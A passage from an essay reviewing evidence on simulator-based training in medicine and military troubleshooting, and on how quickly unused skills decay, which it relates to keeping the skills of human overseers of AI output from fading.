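| Procedures completed independently | 1.62 times the rate (1.15 to 2.26), 6 trials, 815 procedures | 0.45 times the rate (0.27 to 0.74), 2 trials, 174 procedures |
| Overall performance rating | 0.45 points higher (0.15 to 0.75), 1 trial, 18 procedures | 0.90 points lower (4.40 lower to 2.60 higher), 1 trial, 16 procedures |
| View of the gut lining | 0.60 points better (0.20 to 1.00), 1 trial, 55 procedures | No difference (6.02 worse to 6.02 better), 1 trial, 18 procedures |

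In the top row, trainees who had used a simulator completed far more procedures on their own than untrained beginners did (middle column), but fewer than half as many as beginners who had learned on patients (right-hand column). Whether simulators appear to work can therefore depend on which comparison a reader sees.

Cochrane rates the 0.45 figure as low-certainty and concludes that there isn't enough evidence to advise for or against replacing early patient training with simulators. It also reports that combining simulator and patient training appears to work better than simulator training alone.

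The 0.45 figure is not an estimate of σ either. Finishing a colonoscopy alone requires a certain level of skill, so a group whose members fall just short of that level could finish half as many procedures as a group that is only slightly more skilled. Estimating σ also requires data on hours of practice, which completion rates don't include.

### A trial in which the simulator group did better

*Simulator training for endobronchial ultrasound* (Konge, Clementsen and colleagues, 2015) reported the opposite result for a different procedure. In this one, a doctor passes a scope into the airways, uses ultrasound to find lymph nodes behind the airway wall and takes samples with a needle, often to find out how far a lung cancer has spread. The researchers randomly assigned 16 respiratory physicians who had never done the procedure to learn it on a simulator or by traditional apprenticeship on patients.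 Each physician then performed it on three patients, and three assessors scored the videos without knowing how the physician had trained.

This is a good design for testing whether simulators can replace supervised practice on patients. The simulator group averaged 24.2 points and the apprentices 20.2, and Konge and colleagues concluded that the simulator was more effective. But the published p-value of 0.006 overstates the evidence. It is roughly what one gets by treating all 144 ratings (48 procedures with three assessors each) as independent, although only 16 people performed the procedures. Counting each procedure once gives a p-value of about 0.12.

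The pass rates have a similar problem. Against a passing standard of 28.9 points, the simulator group failed 16 of 24 procedures and the apprentices failed 20 of 24. The abstract reports p < 0.001 for this difference, but a simple calculation from those counts gives about 0.18. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the simulator was much worse than apprenticeship, but it doesn't show that the simulator was better.

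Both groups were also still bad at the procedure. The trial compares two ways of starting to learn, and a simulator may have its largest advantage at that stage because a beginner can repeat one step as often as she likes without a patient present. *Training and certification in endobronchial ultrasound-guided transbronchial needle aspiration* describes the simulator as superior at the beginning of the learning curve and cites earlier studies that found the two methods equally effective. It also reports that even 50 procedures do not guarantee basic competence.

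The European Respiratory Society's training programme for this procedure uses simulation to prepare trainees for work on patients. Trainees study theory and pass an exam, then observe real procedures, practise on a simulator and pass a practical test. After that they work on patients under supervision and submit videos for final certification. According to the article, supervision with the first patients remains essential because no simulator is completely realistic or covers every aspect of the procedure.

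It isn't clear why the simulator looked so much better in surgery than in endoscopy. The simulators differed, and so did the outcomes measured. Completing a procedure alone is a harder test than earning points for technique. With so few trainees, chance could also explain much of the difference.

### Simulators as an extra: keyhole and cataract surgery

For laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, most of the trials Cochrane reviewers found tested simulator practice as an *addition* to standard training. *Virtual reality training for surgical trainees in laparoscopic surgery* (Nagendran, Gurusamy and colleagues, 2013) reviewed eight trials with 109 trainees. Those with extra simulator practice operated about 12 minutes faster (8 to 15) than those without it, whose median operating time was 39 minutes. Their technique also scored higher, but the difference is statistically significant only if the analysis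 assumes that the simulator has the same effect in every trial.

The reviewers chose deaths, serious complications and patients' quality of life as their main outcomes, but none of the eight trials reported any of them. Faster operations are usually welcome, but a surgeon could also finish sooner by checking less.

Data on complications come from cataract surgery, the removal of the eye's clouded lens. The standard measure of quality is how often the surgeon tears the thin capsule behind the lens, because a tear makes infection, retinal detachment and loss of vision much more likely. British hospitals began buying the EyeSi simulator in 2010. It is a mannequin head with instruments, foot pedals and a virtual eye that trainees see through a microscope. *Royal College of Ophthalmologists’ National Ophthalmology Database study of cataract surgery* (Ferris, Donachie and colleagues) examined 17,831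 operations that 265 first- and second-year trainees performed in 29 hospital units between 2009 and 2016.

The tear rate was 3.5% before trainees had access to a simulator and 2.6% afterwards, a difference of 0.9 percentage points (0.4 to 1.5). In units that never had access, the rate was 3.8%. The mix of easy and difficult cases was almost the same in all three groups. If the simulator caused the whole improvement, it would prevent roughly 200 tears a year among junior trainees' patients in the UK.

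The trainees' tear rate fell by about 26% after the simulators arrived, but this may reflect a general improvement, since the rate among UK cataract surgeons of all grades fell by 30% between 2010 and 2017, from 2.0% to 1.4%. Units without a simulator showed almost no improvement, which would count against this explanation, but they contributed only 2,264 operations over seven years and their figures are too noisy to settle it. Most hospitals also kept no record of which simulator exercises each trainee completed, so the study measures access to a simulator and cannot show whether trainees who practised more did better.

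A newer comparison from Australia and New Zealand suggests that the benefit may be mainly a head start. Eye on Optics' *Microsurgical skills course improves early proficiency* describes a course that became mandatory for trainee eye surgeons in 2023. Three months into training, the trainees who took the course had torn the capsule in 1.3% of operations, compared with 2.9% for the 2022 intake. They had also done more operations, averaging 36 compared with 26. By twelve months, the rates were similar, at 1.4% and 1.8%. The head start matters a great deal for patients treated in those first three months, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether simulation could have replaced later operations.

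Randomised evidence has not settled how simulator training compares with supervised practice on patients. Cochrane's *Can virtual reality training cataract surgery supplement or replace other training methods*, which covers research up to June 2021, found that supervisors rated trainees with extra simulator practice higher in the operating room, but it rated the evidence on every outcome as very low quality.

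### Mastery learning

The strongest claims for simulation come from researchers who care more about how trainees use the simulator than about the simulator itself. They build on *deliberate practice*, the psychologist Anders Ericsson's term for effortful practice on a well-defined task just beyond one's ability, with feedback aimed at specific weaknesses. A pianist practises this way by working on the four bars that keep going wrong while a teacher listens, rather than by playing a favourite piece for an hour.

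*Mastery learning* turns this into a course. McGaghie, Wayne and colleagues (2021), in *Deliberate Practice and Mastery Learning*, describe how it works:

1. A panel of experts sets a minimum passing standard, usually a score on a detailed checklist.
2. The trainee takes a test before any teaching, which shows what she can't yet do.
3. She practises those parts on the simulator while an instructor gives feedback.
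4. She takes the test again. If she is below the standard, she gets more practice and feedback and tries again, as often as necessary.
5. She moves on to the next task only after she has met the standard.

Trainees in an ordinary hospital rotation all leave after six weeks, whether they have done a procedure twice or twenty times, so their skill varies. In mastery learning, trainees continue until they reach a set standard, however long that takes.

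The 2021 article describes a study by Barsuk and colleagues on lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back to draw spinal fluid. At the start, one of 58 first-year internal medicine residents met the standard. After a three-hour course, 55 did, and the other three needed less than another hour. The researchers gave the same test to 36 neurology residents at other hospitals, who were further into their training and had learned the procedure on patients. Only two passed, and nearly half could not give the correct place to insert the needle.

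Real work is therefore not always the best training. A resident can do several lumbar punctures without anyone correcting her, and she can't learn much about her technique from how her patients recover. For a narrow skill that people usually learn haphazardly, an hour of well-taught simulation could be worth more than an hour of real work. The equation of Catalini and colleagues excludes this possibility by capping σ at 1. But Barsuk and colleagues tested everyone on a mannequin, using a checklist that the first-year residents had trained on and the neurologists had not, so the study doesn't show which group was better with patients.

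The most cited summary of this research, *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011), has the same problem. It combined 14 studies with 633 learners, and every study favoured simulation. The pooled effect was a correlation of 0.71, which the 2021 article converts to a difference of two standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average simulator-trained learner would score higher than about 98% of the comparison group.

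The review by McGaghie and colleagues provides little evidence on whether simulation can replace traditional clinical education, though they call it a head-to-head comparison of the two. Four of its 14 studies had no separate comparison group and measured the same trainees before and after the course. Only about four tested people on real patients or used records of real emergencies, while the others relied mostly on mannequins, pig models and computer tests. The inclusion criteria also did not require the simulator group to spend less time with patients, so the review could compare residents who took a simulation course on top of their ward work with residents who did only the ward work and therefore had less training.

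*Simulation instructional design features with differences in clinical outcomes* (Low, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that compared ways of running simulation training and measured clinical outcomes. In one Belgian trial, 30 final-year medical students who were about to become surgical residents trained on a series of simulators. Those who had to reach a set standard before moving on caused less bleeding and liver damage in later, real gallbladder operations than those who trained without that requirement. But studies that tested single components of mastery learning had mixed results, so it is unclear which components improve clinical outcomes.

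Eleven of the studies compared types of simulator, such as a cheap physical model and an expensive virtual one, and no type was clearly superior. This fits Bainbridge's point that a simulator can teach well without being very realistic. How trainees treat errors may matter more. In a Danish trial, 60 medical students learned obstetric ultrasound on a simulator. One group was taught to avoid errors, and the other received *error management training*, which treats errors as something to make and learn from. With real pregnant patients, the error management group scored 68% and the other group scored 52%. Simulators suit this method because trainees' errors on them harm nobody.

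### Trials in which simulation did not help

Kamau-Mitchell (2025), in *But does it work with real patients*, argues that enthusiasm for simulation is greater than the evidence supports. She criticises Health Education England, which organised doctors' training and made simulation central to its plans. She looked for experiments that tested newly qualified doctors on real patients after simulation training. Ten publications qualified out of 7,792 abstracts.

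Most of the trials found that simulator practice had little or no benefit on most measures. In one trial with 34 residents, simulator practice at inserting a central line (a tube into a large vein) made no significant difference to any of ten performance measures or to complications. In another, 38 interns learned several procedures on children, and those who had practised on simulators were no more successful at lumbar puncture or drawing blood than those who had observed senior colleagues.

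In two studies, simulator-trained doctors did worse than doctors without that training. In one, thirteen paediatric residents took a two-hour course on a mannequin in how to insert a breathing tube. With real patients, they completed 65% of the steps on a checklist, compared with 83% for an earlier group that had not taken the course. In the other, 80 surgical residents who had trained on a keyhole-surgery simulator took longer over real operations than 60 who had not.

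Defenders of simulation can reasonably object to those two results that neither study was randomised and that both compared the trainees with doctors from an earlier period, when supervision, patients or the amount of other practice may have differed. The keyhole surgery paper also included a small randomised trial, which found no difference. Null results in groups of 12 or 38 doctors are weak evidence that simulation doesn't work, for the same reason that a high p-value in the nursing trial was weak evidence of equivalence.

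Several of the courses were also very short, in one case 30 to 40 minutes, and few resembled mastery learning. One that did, in which 18 residents learned to close an abdominal incision, produced better technique in the operating room. Kamau-Mitchell considers it a limitation that these residents had to reach proficiency on the simulator before they could operate, but supporters of mastery learning would consider that requirement essential to the method. Her searches date from 2015, and the newer endoscopy review has better evidence that simulator training is more effective than no training.

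Her broader complaint still holds, however. Doctors who enjoy a course or improve on the mannequin may be no better with patients, and many evaluations don't test whether they are. She recommends that hospitals keep simulation but combine it with supervised work on patients and job shadowing, which is close to what the European ultrasound programme does.

### Surgical trainees who lost their place at the table

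In all of these studies, someone planned how the trainees would learn. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn to work alongside machines, documented what happened when a new technology removed practice without anyone intending it. He observed traditional and robotic surgery at five sites over two years and interviewed surgeons and trainees from 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

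In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant. A resident holds tissue back, then stitches, then does gradually larger parts of the operation. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon sits at a console and can control all the instruments alone, so the resident isn't needed and spends much of the operation watching. Residents were still officially supposed to learn by gradually doing more, but this no longer produced competent robotic surgeons.

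A minority became competent anyway, by means that went against the profession's norms. They specialised in robotics early, and their general training suffered. They spent long hours rehearsing on simulators and with recordings of operations. They also found opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although the rules required a great deal.

These trainees therefore learned partly from simulation and partly from real operations that most of their peers didn't get. Beane's fieldwork cannot separate the effects of the two, and unusually determined residents might have succeeded some other way. But the mechanism is close to the one Yu and Moon describe in software, and access to a simulator did not by itself restore the lost practice.

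### Judging someone else's work

The trials in this field measure how smoothly a trainee handles the instruments, how long she takes, whether she finishes without help and, less often, whether she injures the patient. In Gan's terms, these all measure execution, and none of the trials described here tested evaluation.

Some of these skills are closer than others to what overseeing AI requires. In endobronchial ultrasound, a doctor who mistakes one lymph node for another can make a patient's cancer appear too advanced for surgery, so recognising what is on the screen matters as much as handling the needle. The 2021 article by McGaghie and colleagues also mentions mastery courses in reading X-rays and screening for melanoma, where the trainee's whole task is to judge a case. But the outcomes in the Cochrane endoscopy review don't include how many polyps trainees found, even though researchers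 have used polyp detection to test experienced endoscopists who worked with AI.

McGaghie and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that their results did not cover medical decision-making or judgement under pressure, and that nobody knew whether deliberate practice suited those skills. Later mastery courses have taught doctors to manage prolonged seizures and to break bad news, so the method isn't limited to physical procedures. But it needs experts who can write down in advance what a good performance looks like. That is feasible for a seizure protocol but much harder for a review of unfamiliar software, where the important error may be one nobody thought to put on the checklist.

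A direct test would not be difficult to run. In the trial by Konge and colleagues, assessors scored videos of other doctors' procedures consistently enough to support decisions about certification. Researchers could show such videos to doctors trained on simulators and to doctors trained on patients, and see whose scores came closer to the experts'. They could also study when supervising surgeons take over from trainees. The Australian and New Zealand study used these takeovers to measure the trainee's performance, but each one was also a supervisor's decision to reject someone else's work, which could have come too early or too late.

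## Military technicians trained on simulated faults

Diagnosing a broken machine is closer to overseeing AI than steering an endoscope is. The technician examines a system that other people built and has to find the real cause of a fault, because replacing the wrong part leaves the fault in place. In two US military programmes, trainees practised diagnosing artificial faults and then took the same tests as technicians with about ten years on the job. The trainees did about as well or better on most of the tests. Catalini and colleagues assume that training can compress years of experience into months, and these programmes support that assumption much better than their equation does.

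### The F-15 repair shop

When an electronic unit on an F-15 fighter seems faulty, the ground crew removes it and sends it to a repair shop. A technician connects the unit to a test station, a large machine that feeds it the signals it would receive in the aircraft and measures its response. Occasionally the station itself breaks, and the technician must trace a signal through equipment whose workings are mostly hidden. Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, estimates that becoming expert at this takes eight to ten years.

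Apprentices spend part of that time waiting, because stations rarely break. When one does, the apprentice may not get to work on it. Parker explains in *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* that a shop's first priority is to keep aircraft flying, so the most experienced technicians often take the difficult faults. Surgical residents lost practice in robotic operations for a similar reason. Parker also describes an early version of the worry about AI. The Air Force had given technicians step-by-step guides and machines that diagnosed their own faults, so that the job would require less skill. She argues that relying on these aids kept technicians from developing the expertise they needed when the aids failed.

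In the 1980s, Air Force researchers and the University of Pittsburgh developed Sherlock, which let apprentices practise on a simulated station. Its designers first had to find out how experts reason, which experts can only partly explain when asked. Hall, Gott and Pokorny (1995), in *A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe how they had experts work in pairs. One expert made up a fault, and the other tried to find it without knowing the cause, because experts who know the answer consider far fewer possibilities. The second expert might propose measuring the voltage at one end of a cable, because a normal reading would rule out everything before it. His colleague told him the reading, and he said what he concluded from it. At each step, an interviewer recorded his reason, his action, the result and his interpretation. More than 200 technicians took part in the studies behind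 this method, and three expert technicians joined the laboratory to work on the project.

The first version of Sherlock contained 34 faults in a fixed order. A trainee saw pictures of the station's controls and chose what to measure, inspect or replace. The official manual usually suggested a repair, but most of these repairs didn't work, so she had to reason for herself. If she got stuck, she could ask for up to five levels of hints, from a summary of what she had done to detailed instructions for the next step. The program also interrupted her if she forgot to switch off a dangerous voltage. A second version added something like a debriefing, in which she compared her solution with an expert's and diagnosed her own mistakes before seeing the program's assessment.

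### Twenty hours of practice

In the first trial, which Parker describes, researchers matched 32 technicians in pairs by skill and randomly assigned one of each pair to Sherlock. Those trainees, who averaged 28 months of experience, used it for about 20 hours over three weeks, while the control group continued ordinary on-the-job training. Before the trial, the two groups had similar scores, 56 and 53. Afterwards, the Sherlock group scored about 20 points higher than the control group and roughly as high as airmen with an average of nine and a half years in the field. Five to six months later, it was still about 15 points ahead.

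In a more striking summary of the Sherlock research, Fletcher and Morrison (2014) write in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, a report on a later Navy programme, that 20 to 25 hours of practice improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years of work did. Four years is about 8,000 working hours, so taken literally, an hour on Sherlock was worth more than 300 hours in the shop, whereas Catalini and colleagues cap σ at 1.

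The figure is plausible only because so few of those 8,000 hours involve a difficult fault. If, to use invented numbers, a shop gets one such fault a month and senior technicians take three out of four, an apprentice gets three a year. She would need more than eleven years to work through as many as Sherlock contains. A short course can fit them in because it leaves out the time between them. Software can also skip the slow, routine parts of a repair and put the faults in a sensible order. It can immediately show the trainee where her reasoning went wrong, whereas in the shop she might swap parts until the station worked and never learn what had been wrong with it.

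σ is therefore not a fixed property of a simulator. It also depends on what happens during the real hours, and it should be highest for skills that real work seldom exercises. Sherlock's results say little about replacing the rest of the job, because the trainees already had more than two years of experience, on average, to help them understand the simulated faults.

### Did the apprentices match the veterans?

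The main test was a conversation in which an examiner described a fault, the technician said what he would do, and the examiner told him the result. This avoided tying up expensive equipment, but it closely resembled what the Sherlock group had been practising, while the veterans had spent their years repairing actual machines. The comparison between apprentices and veterans therefore probably overstates how much Sherlock helped.

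A trial of the second version partly addressed this problem. Gott reports results for 41 less experienced technicians, 18 of whom used Sherlock, and 13 veterans who averaged more than ten years' experience. They also diagnosed faults on "Frankenstation", equipment that was new to them.

| Average score | No Sherlock | Sherlock | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar station, first spoken test | 59 | 95 | 85 |
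| Familiar station, second spoken test | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Familiar station, written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Frankenstation, spoken test | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Frankenstation, written test | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The Sherlock group kept its lead over the other apprentices on the unfamiliar machine, so they had learned more than a list of faults. They also took more of the difficult voltage measurements. Technicians who have run out of ideas often resort to replacing parts, and the Sherlock group did this much less than the other apprentices. But the veterans moved ahead of the Sherlock group on the unfamiliar machine. With groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. It may also be that long experience teaches a flexibility that a short course doesn't, which would matter for overseers because they will often face systems they have never seen.

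Gott's team had helped build the program it was evaluating, and her paper declares "a victory for successful learning in the modern workplace". However, in at least the first trial, the testers did not know who had used Sherlock. Neither trial shows whether the shops repaired their stations faster.

### A sixteen-week course for new sailors

The second programme trained people with no experience of the work. The US Navy trains about 2,000 sailors a year to run its ships' computer networks, yet its technicians were sending about 5,000 problems a year that they couldn't solve to civilian experts on shore. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, paid for a new course called the Digital Tutor. It lasted 16 weeks, the time the Navy already allowed for initial training.

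The designers wanted software that would teach like a good private tutor. They auditioned experts by having each one teach a student for half an hour, and hired 24. Software already covered the first week of the course. The tutors taught the other 15 weeks to a small group of sailors, mostly one to one, while the designers recorded the conversations. Recruiting the tutors and running this first course used about half the budget. Tutors and engineers then went through the recordings together and turned them into software.

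Sailors on the finished course practised on real software, the same systems that ships used, but without a ship's other duties and pressures. The Digital Tutor rarely gave answers. It asked sailors why something had or hadn't worked, even when they were right, and made them explain the idea behind their solutions. Everyone spent about a week on each topic, and those who learned quickly got harder problems. Mastery learning instead fixes the standard and lets the time vary.

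People still did some of the teaching. After six hours with the software, sailors usually had a two-hour study session with a Navy instructor. An expert often came to the last session of the week to answer difficult questions.

### The test in San Diego

In spring 2012, the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fletcher and Morrison worked, compared three groups of 12. One group had just finished the Digital Tutor course. Another had finished 35 weeks of classroom and laboratory training. The third was made up of technicians who averaged 9.6 years' experience and whose commands had picked them as especially capable.

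For two and a half days, teams of three worked through faults based on real requests for help from ships. Navy experts scored each solution from 0 to 5 and counted the fault as solved if the score was at least 4. They also recorded any harmful changes the team had made and not undone, since technicians cause about a fifth of the problems that ships report.

| Outcome | Digital Tutor | Classroom | Experienced |
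|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Share of attempted faults solved | 74% | 38% | 52% |
| Harmful changes left per attempted fault | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Network design, score out of 5 | 3.89 | 1.71 | 2.73 |
| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% |
| Written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |

The Digital Tutor group solved twice as many faults as the experienced technicians. Fletcher and Morrison report a difference in total scores of 4.19 standard deviations, which is extraordinary for any kind of training, but they calculated it from the totals of four teams per group, which vary much less than individual scores. In an earlier assessment of sailors working alone, those who had completed seven weeks of the Digital Tutor averaged 26.6 points, compared with 5.7 for graduates of a 19-week classroom course. That difference, 1.86 standard deviations,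 is still very large.

The network design result is much weaker. Only two teams from each group took part, and the differences in total scores were not statistically significant.

### Were the comparisons fair?

Scores on the military's general aptitude test don't suggest that the Navy gave the new course its best recruits. The classroom group averaged about four percentile points higher than the Digital Tutor group. It also consisted of the first 12 students in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, which should have made it stronger than average. However, Fletcher and Morrison describe no random assignment of recruits to courses and don't explain how they chose 12 Digital Tutor graduates from two classes of 20.

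The evaluators had not built the course, which is an advantage over the Sherlock trials. But they worked under contract to the Defense Department, which had also paid for the course through DARPA. The experienced technicians were easy to recognise by their age and rank, so the scorers could not have been fully blind.

I find the choice of faults more troubling. The test faults came from a database of 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent to shore because nobody on board could solve the problem. Experienced technicians were therefore tested on problems that people like them had already failed to solve, though some turned out to be easy. Many also had narrower experience than the course covered, since technicians on large ships often specialise. Assessments during the course's development had used faults from the same database, so its designers had a good idea of what the final test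 would involve. Fletcher and Morrison don't report how closely the practice faults matched the test faults.

Some resemblance is legitimate, because the Navy wanted sailors who could solve exactly these problems. But the result shows that the graduates were better at a particular kind of diagnosis soon after training, which falls far short of showing that 16 weeks taught them everything a technician learns in nine years.

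The graduates went straight to jobs in the fleet, but the report has no data on how well they performed. It does describe a later 18-week civilian version, which 97 mostly unemployed military veterans completed. Six months afterwards, all but one of those who looked for IT work had found it, at a median salary of $73,000, which was typical for a network administrator with three to five years' experience. Employers evidently valued the graduates, but there was no comparison group, and salaries don't measure how well someone diagnoses faults.

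Fletcher and Morrison also cite an at-sea trial of another Navy trainer, for sonar operators. Two days of training increased the area a submarine could search effectively by a factor of 10.5. Unlike Sherlock and the Digital Tutor, this trainer has a result from real work.

### The exercise that experience won

The experienced technicians scored higher on security, with 69% of the available points compared with 44% for the Digital Tutor group. The first group of sailors, taught by the human tutors, had also scored lower than experienced technicians on security. Neither difference was statistically significant.

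Fletcher and Morrison blame the teaching. Soon after the human-tutored course began, the main security expert's command recalled him. His replacements knew less and taught much of the material in lectures, and the software never made up for it. If this explanation is right, the method failed only where good tutors hadn't supplied the material.

Another possible explanation is that experience helps people notice problems more than it helps them diagnose problems that someone else has already reported. In the troubleshooting exercise, each team received a ticket describing a problem, while in the security exercise, it received a system and had to find the violations itself. The security exercise is closer to checking AI output, which usually comes with no indication that something is wrong, so this explanation should worry anyone who wants to train overseers this way. The test can't separate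 the two explanations, because the topic with the weakest teaching was also the one in which teams had to search for faults.

### Why the method spread slowly

Lajoie, Eggan and Lesgold, in *Instructional Strategies for a Coached Practice Environment*, call Sherlock "a massive undertaking", and it covered only one type of equipment. It originally ran on specialised computers that the repair shops didn't have, so the developers had to rebuild it for ordinary PCs. They also wanted Air Force staff to be able to maintain it. Hall and colleagues wrote their interview guide partly so that non-scientists could collect the material for new courses.

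The Digital Tutor was also expensive, but Fletcher and Morrison cite a 2010 estimate that classroom training costs about $180,000 more per sailor than the Tutor, counting the seven years of work needed to reach the same level. That saving depends on the graduates matching technicians with seven years' experience. The estimate should also subtract the value of the work those technicians do while they learn, and Fletcher and Morrison don't say whether it does.

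Even if the saving is real, whoever builds a course pays at the start, while the benefits appear years later and often go to another part of the organisation. Such software also needs expert programmers, because the simpler tools that let teachers write their own computer lessons couldn't produce it.

Fletcher reports that participants in an October 2017 workshop on digital tutors agreed the technology was ready for wider and more routine use. Five years later, DARPA officials were promoting a new competition for adult-learning software, according to Route Fifty's *Can AI Tutors Give the Nation’s Workforce a Competitive Edge?* (2022). Matuschak notes in *DARPA Digital Tutor* that Eric Bailey, who describes himself as largely responsible for the original tutor, has since founded a company with former colleagues that appears to focus on early mathematics. The Navy results don't seem to have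 led many other professions to build similar courses.

### Simulators need experienced people

Both programmes taught less experienced people what others had learned from years of doing the work. Sherlock's simulated faults came from technicians who had repaired real stations. The Digital Tutor relied on 24 experts for its teaching. Its final test used thousands of problems that had occurred on ships, and relied on senior technicians who could recognise a good solution.

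Training on simulated faults requires far fewer experts than ordinary apprenticeship. Once 24 tutors have supplied the material, software can use it to teach thousands of sailors. But somebody has to keep the material current. The 2012 test systems ran Windows XP, and someone had to encounter faults in newer software before anyone could turn them into realistic exercises. If AI writes the exercises, someone still has to know enough to judge whether they are right.

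Trainees also need people who can see what the simulator leaves out. Some Sherlock users thought the program's advice was too narrow or incomplete, so they asked senior technicians in the shop for a second opinion. Those technicians had learned on real equipment and could judge both the simulator and the trainees.

Neither programme threatened this supply of experts, because Sherlock's apprentices worked in repair shops and the Digital Tutor's graduates went to the fleet, where some of them could gain the experience to write the next set of cases. If AI takes over the repairs, today's experts can still write one good course, but their successors may have only that course to learn from.

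## How fast unused skills fade

People start to lose a skill when they stop using it, whether they learned it on a simulator or on real cases. Overseers are likely to face this problem because they may approve AI output for months without doing any of the underlying work. The speed of the loss determines how often they need to practise. Catalini and colleagues call this speed *d* in their equation, and they assumed its value. Psychologists have studied *skill decay* for more than a century, but much of their evidence concerns manual skills.

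### How researchers measure decay

In a typical experiment, researchers teach people a task, test them at the end of training, and repeat the test after days or months without practice. To compare tasks, researchers divide the drop in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. After a loss of one standard deviation, an average trainee scores below the level that about 84% of the group had reached at the end of training.

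The second test can hide some of the loss, because people relearn a skill while they take the test. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a golfer who takes ten putts after a long break. The first misses by more than two feet, and the others stop within six inches of the hole. The average looks respectable mostly because the golfer relearned quickly. In an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, the first attempt matters most, because a nurse can't relearn the skill through repeated tries on the patient.

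Tatel used the first attempt whenever a study reported it, but many studies report only an average. Of the 1,352 results in the dissertation, 378 show people doing better after the break. Most of those breaks lasted a week or less, so the second test may have continued the training. The other 122 breaks were longer, and some participants probably practised during them, such as medical students who had access to a simulator. Others may have slowed down to avoid errors, in which case a study that counted only errors would find no loss. In 16 of the 122 cases, the researchers measured both speed and accuracy, and one improved while the other got worse.

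Ackerman and Tatel (2024), in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, had 150 people learn air traffic control simulations and visual search tasks and return a month later. How much skill the participants appeared to have lost depended on how the researchers scored and analysed the same performances.

### Half the gain in six to thirteen months

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), the largest review of this research, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. The table gives its figures for monthly skill loss and for the time people took to lose half of what they had gained from training. The figures for the size of the original gain and the time until it was all lost come from Tatel's dissertation, which used almost the same data.

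| What the test measured | Original gain (standard deviations) | Loss per month | Half the gain lost | All of it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.08 | 6.5 months | just over 15 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.06 | 13 months | about 27 months |
| Both combined | 2.47 | 0.06 | 11 months | about 30 months |

At a loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month, accuracy should fall by only about 0.5 standard deviations in 6.5 months, which is a third of the original gain rather than half. The two figures differ because the fitted line starts 0.25 standard deviations below the score at the end of training. People may lose some skill in the first few days and then decline more slowly.

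Results varied widely around these averages. The length of the break explained only about 14% of the real differences between accuracy results and 5% of those between speed results. The figures for breaks of a year or more also come from few studies. Nearly half of the breaks in Tatel's main analysis were shorter than a week, and only 14 out of 493 were longer than a year.

People's monthly loss of accuracy was 0.11 standard deviations smaller on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and they generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones. Tatel could not separate these two effects, because the laboratory tasks were also simpler. The monthly loss was also 0.06 standard deviations smaller when people had some chance to use the skill during the break, even if only in an earlier retest.

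### From a half-life to a monthly rate

In Catalini and colleagues' equation, people who don't practice lose a constant share of their remaining expertise in each period, which is exponential decay. If accuracy decayed this way with a half-life of 6.5 months, people would lose 1 − 0.5^(1/6.5), or about 10%, of their remaining accuracy each month. The half-lives for speed and for mixed measures would give monthly losses of about 5% and 6%.

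A half-life of 6.5 months corresponds to a *d* of about 1.3 per year, compared with 0.1 in the earlier example. An employer who relied on the slower rate might schedule refresher training years too late.

The conversion is only an illustration, because the review does not establish that skills fade exponentially. Tatel fitted a straight line, on which people lose a constant *amount* each month. Curves fit the speed and mixed results no better. They fit the accuracy results better, but Tatel rejected them because they implied that people sometimes regain skill without practising. For accuracy, the line and the exponential curve differ little at first, but after 15 months about 5% of the original gain remains on the line and about 20% on the curve.

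### Does judgement fade faster?

Tatel and Ackerman covered only skills with a motor component, such as inserting a breathing tube or steering a vehicle. Tatel's criteria excluded multiple-choice tests and tasks that people complete only by speaking, so most tests of the ability to find a mistake in a contract would not have qualified.

An older meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998) also included cognitive tasks. According to Tatel's account, people lost almost nothing within a day and 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more, though only three data points covered more than a year. The average loss was 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. These averages combine breaks of all lengths, so they don't establish how much faster cognitive skills fade. In a later meta-analysis of workplace-relevant tasks, Wang and colleagues also found that people retained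 physical tasks better than cognitive ones.

Checking AI output is mostly mental work, so the finding by Arthur and colleagues is more relevant to overseers than the monthly rates in the 2025 review. It suggests that overseers' skills could fade faster than those rates imply. But some of the older studies asked people to memorise nonsense syllables, which has little in common with reviewing software. A programmer who understands why a piece of code is dangerous can often use that understanding to work out a detail she has forgotten, which isn't possible with nonsense syllables.

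The Air Force technicians who trained on Sherlock are a closer comparison, because they had learned to diagnose faults. They lost about a quarter of their lead in five to six months. That is slower than the average loss of accuracy in the 2025 review, but the technicians were still working in the repair shop, where they could use some of what they had learned.

### Resuscitation: trained staff who fall below the standard

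Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) combines chest compressions with breaths to keep blood and oxygen moving when a patient's heart has stopped. It is a good case for studying how skills fade because many health workers must know it but seldom use it. It also has an agreed standard for doing it well, and sensors in a manikin can measure the depth and speed of each compression.

Smith, Gilcreast and Pierce trained 133 nurses and randomly assigned them to a final test after three, six, nine or twelve months. *Nurses' ACLS, BLS Skills Erode Quickly, Study Confirms* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reports that 63% passed the basic life support test at three months and 58% at twelve. On advanced life support, 30% passed at three months and 14% at twelve, although the nurses retained their theoretical knowledge. The small difference between the basic test results at three and twelve months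 suggests that most of the nurses who fell below the standard did so within the first three months.

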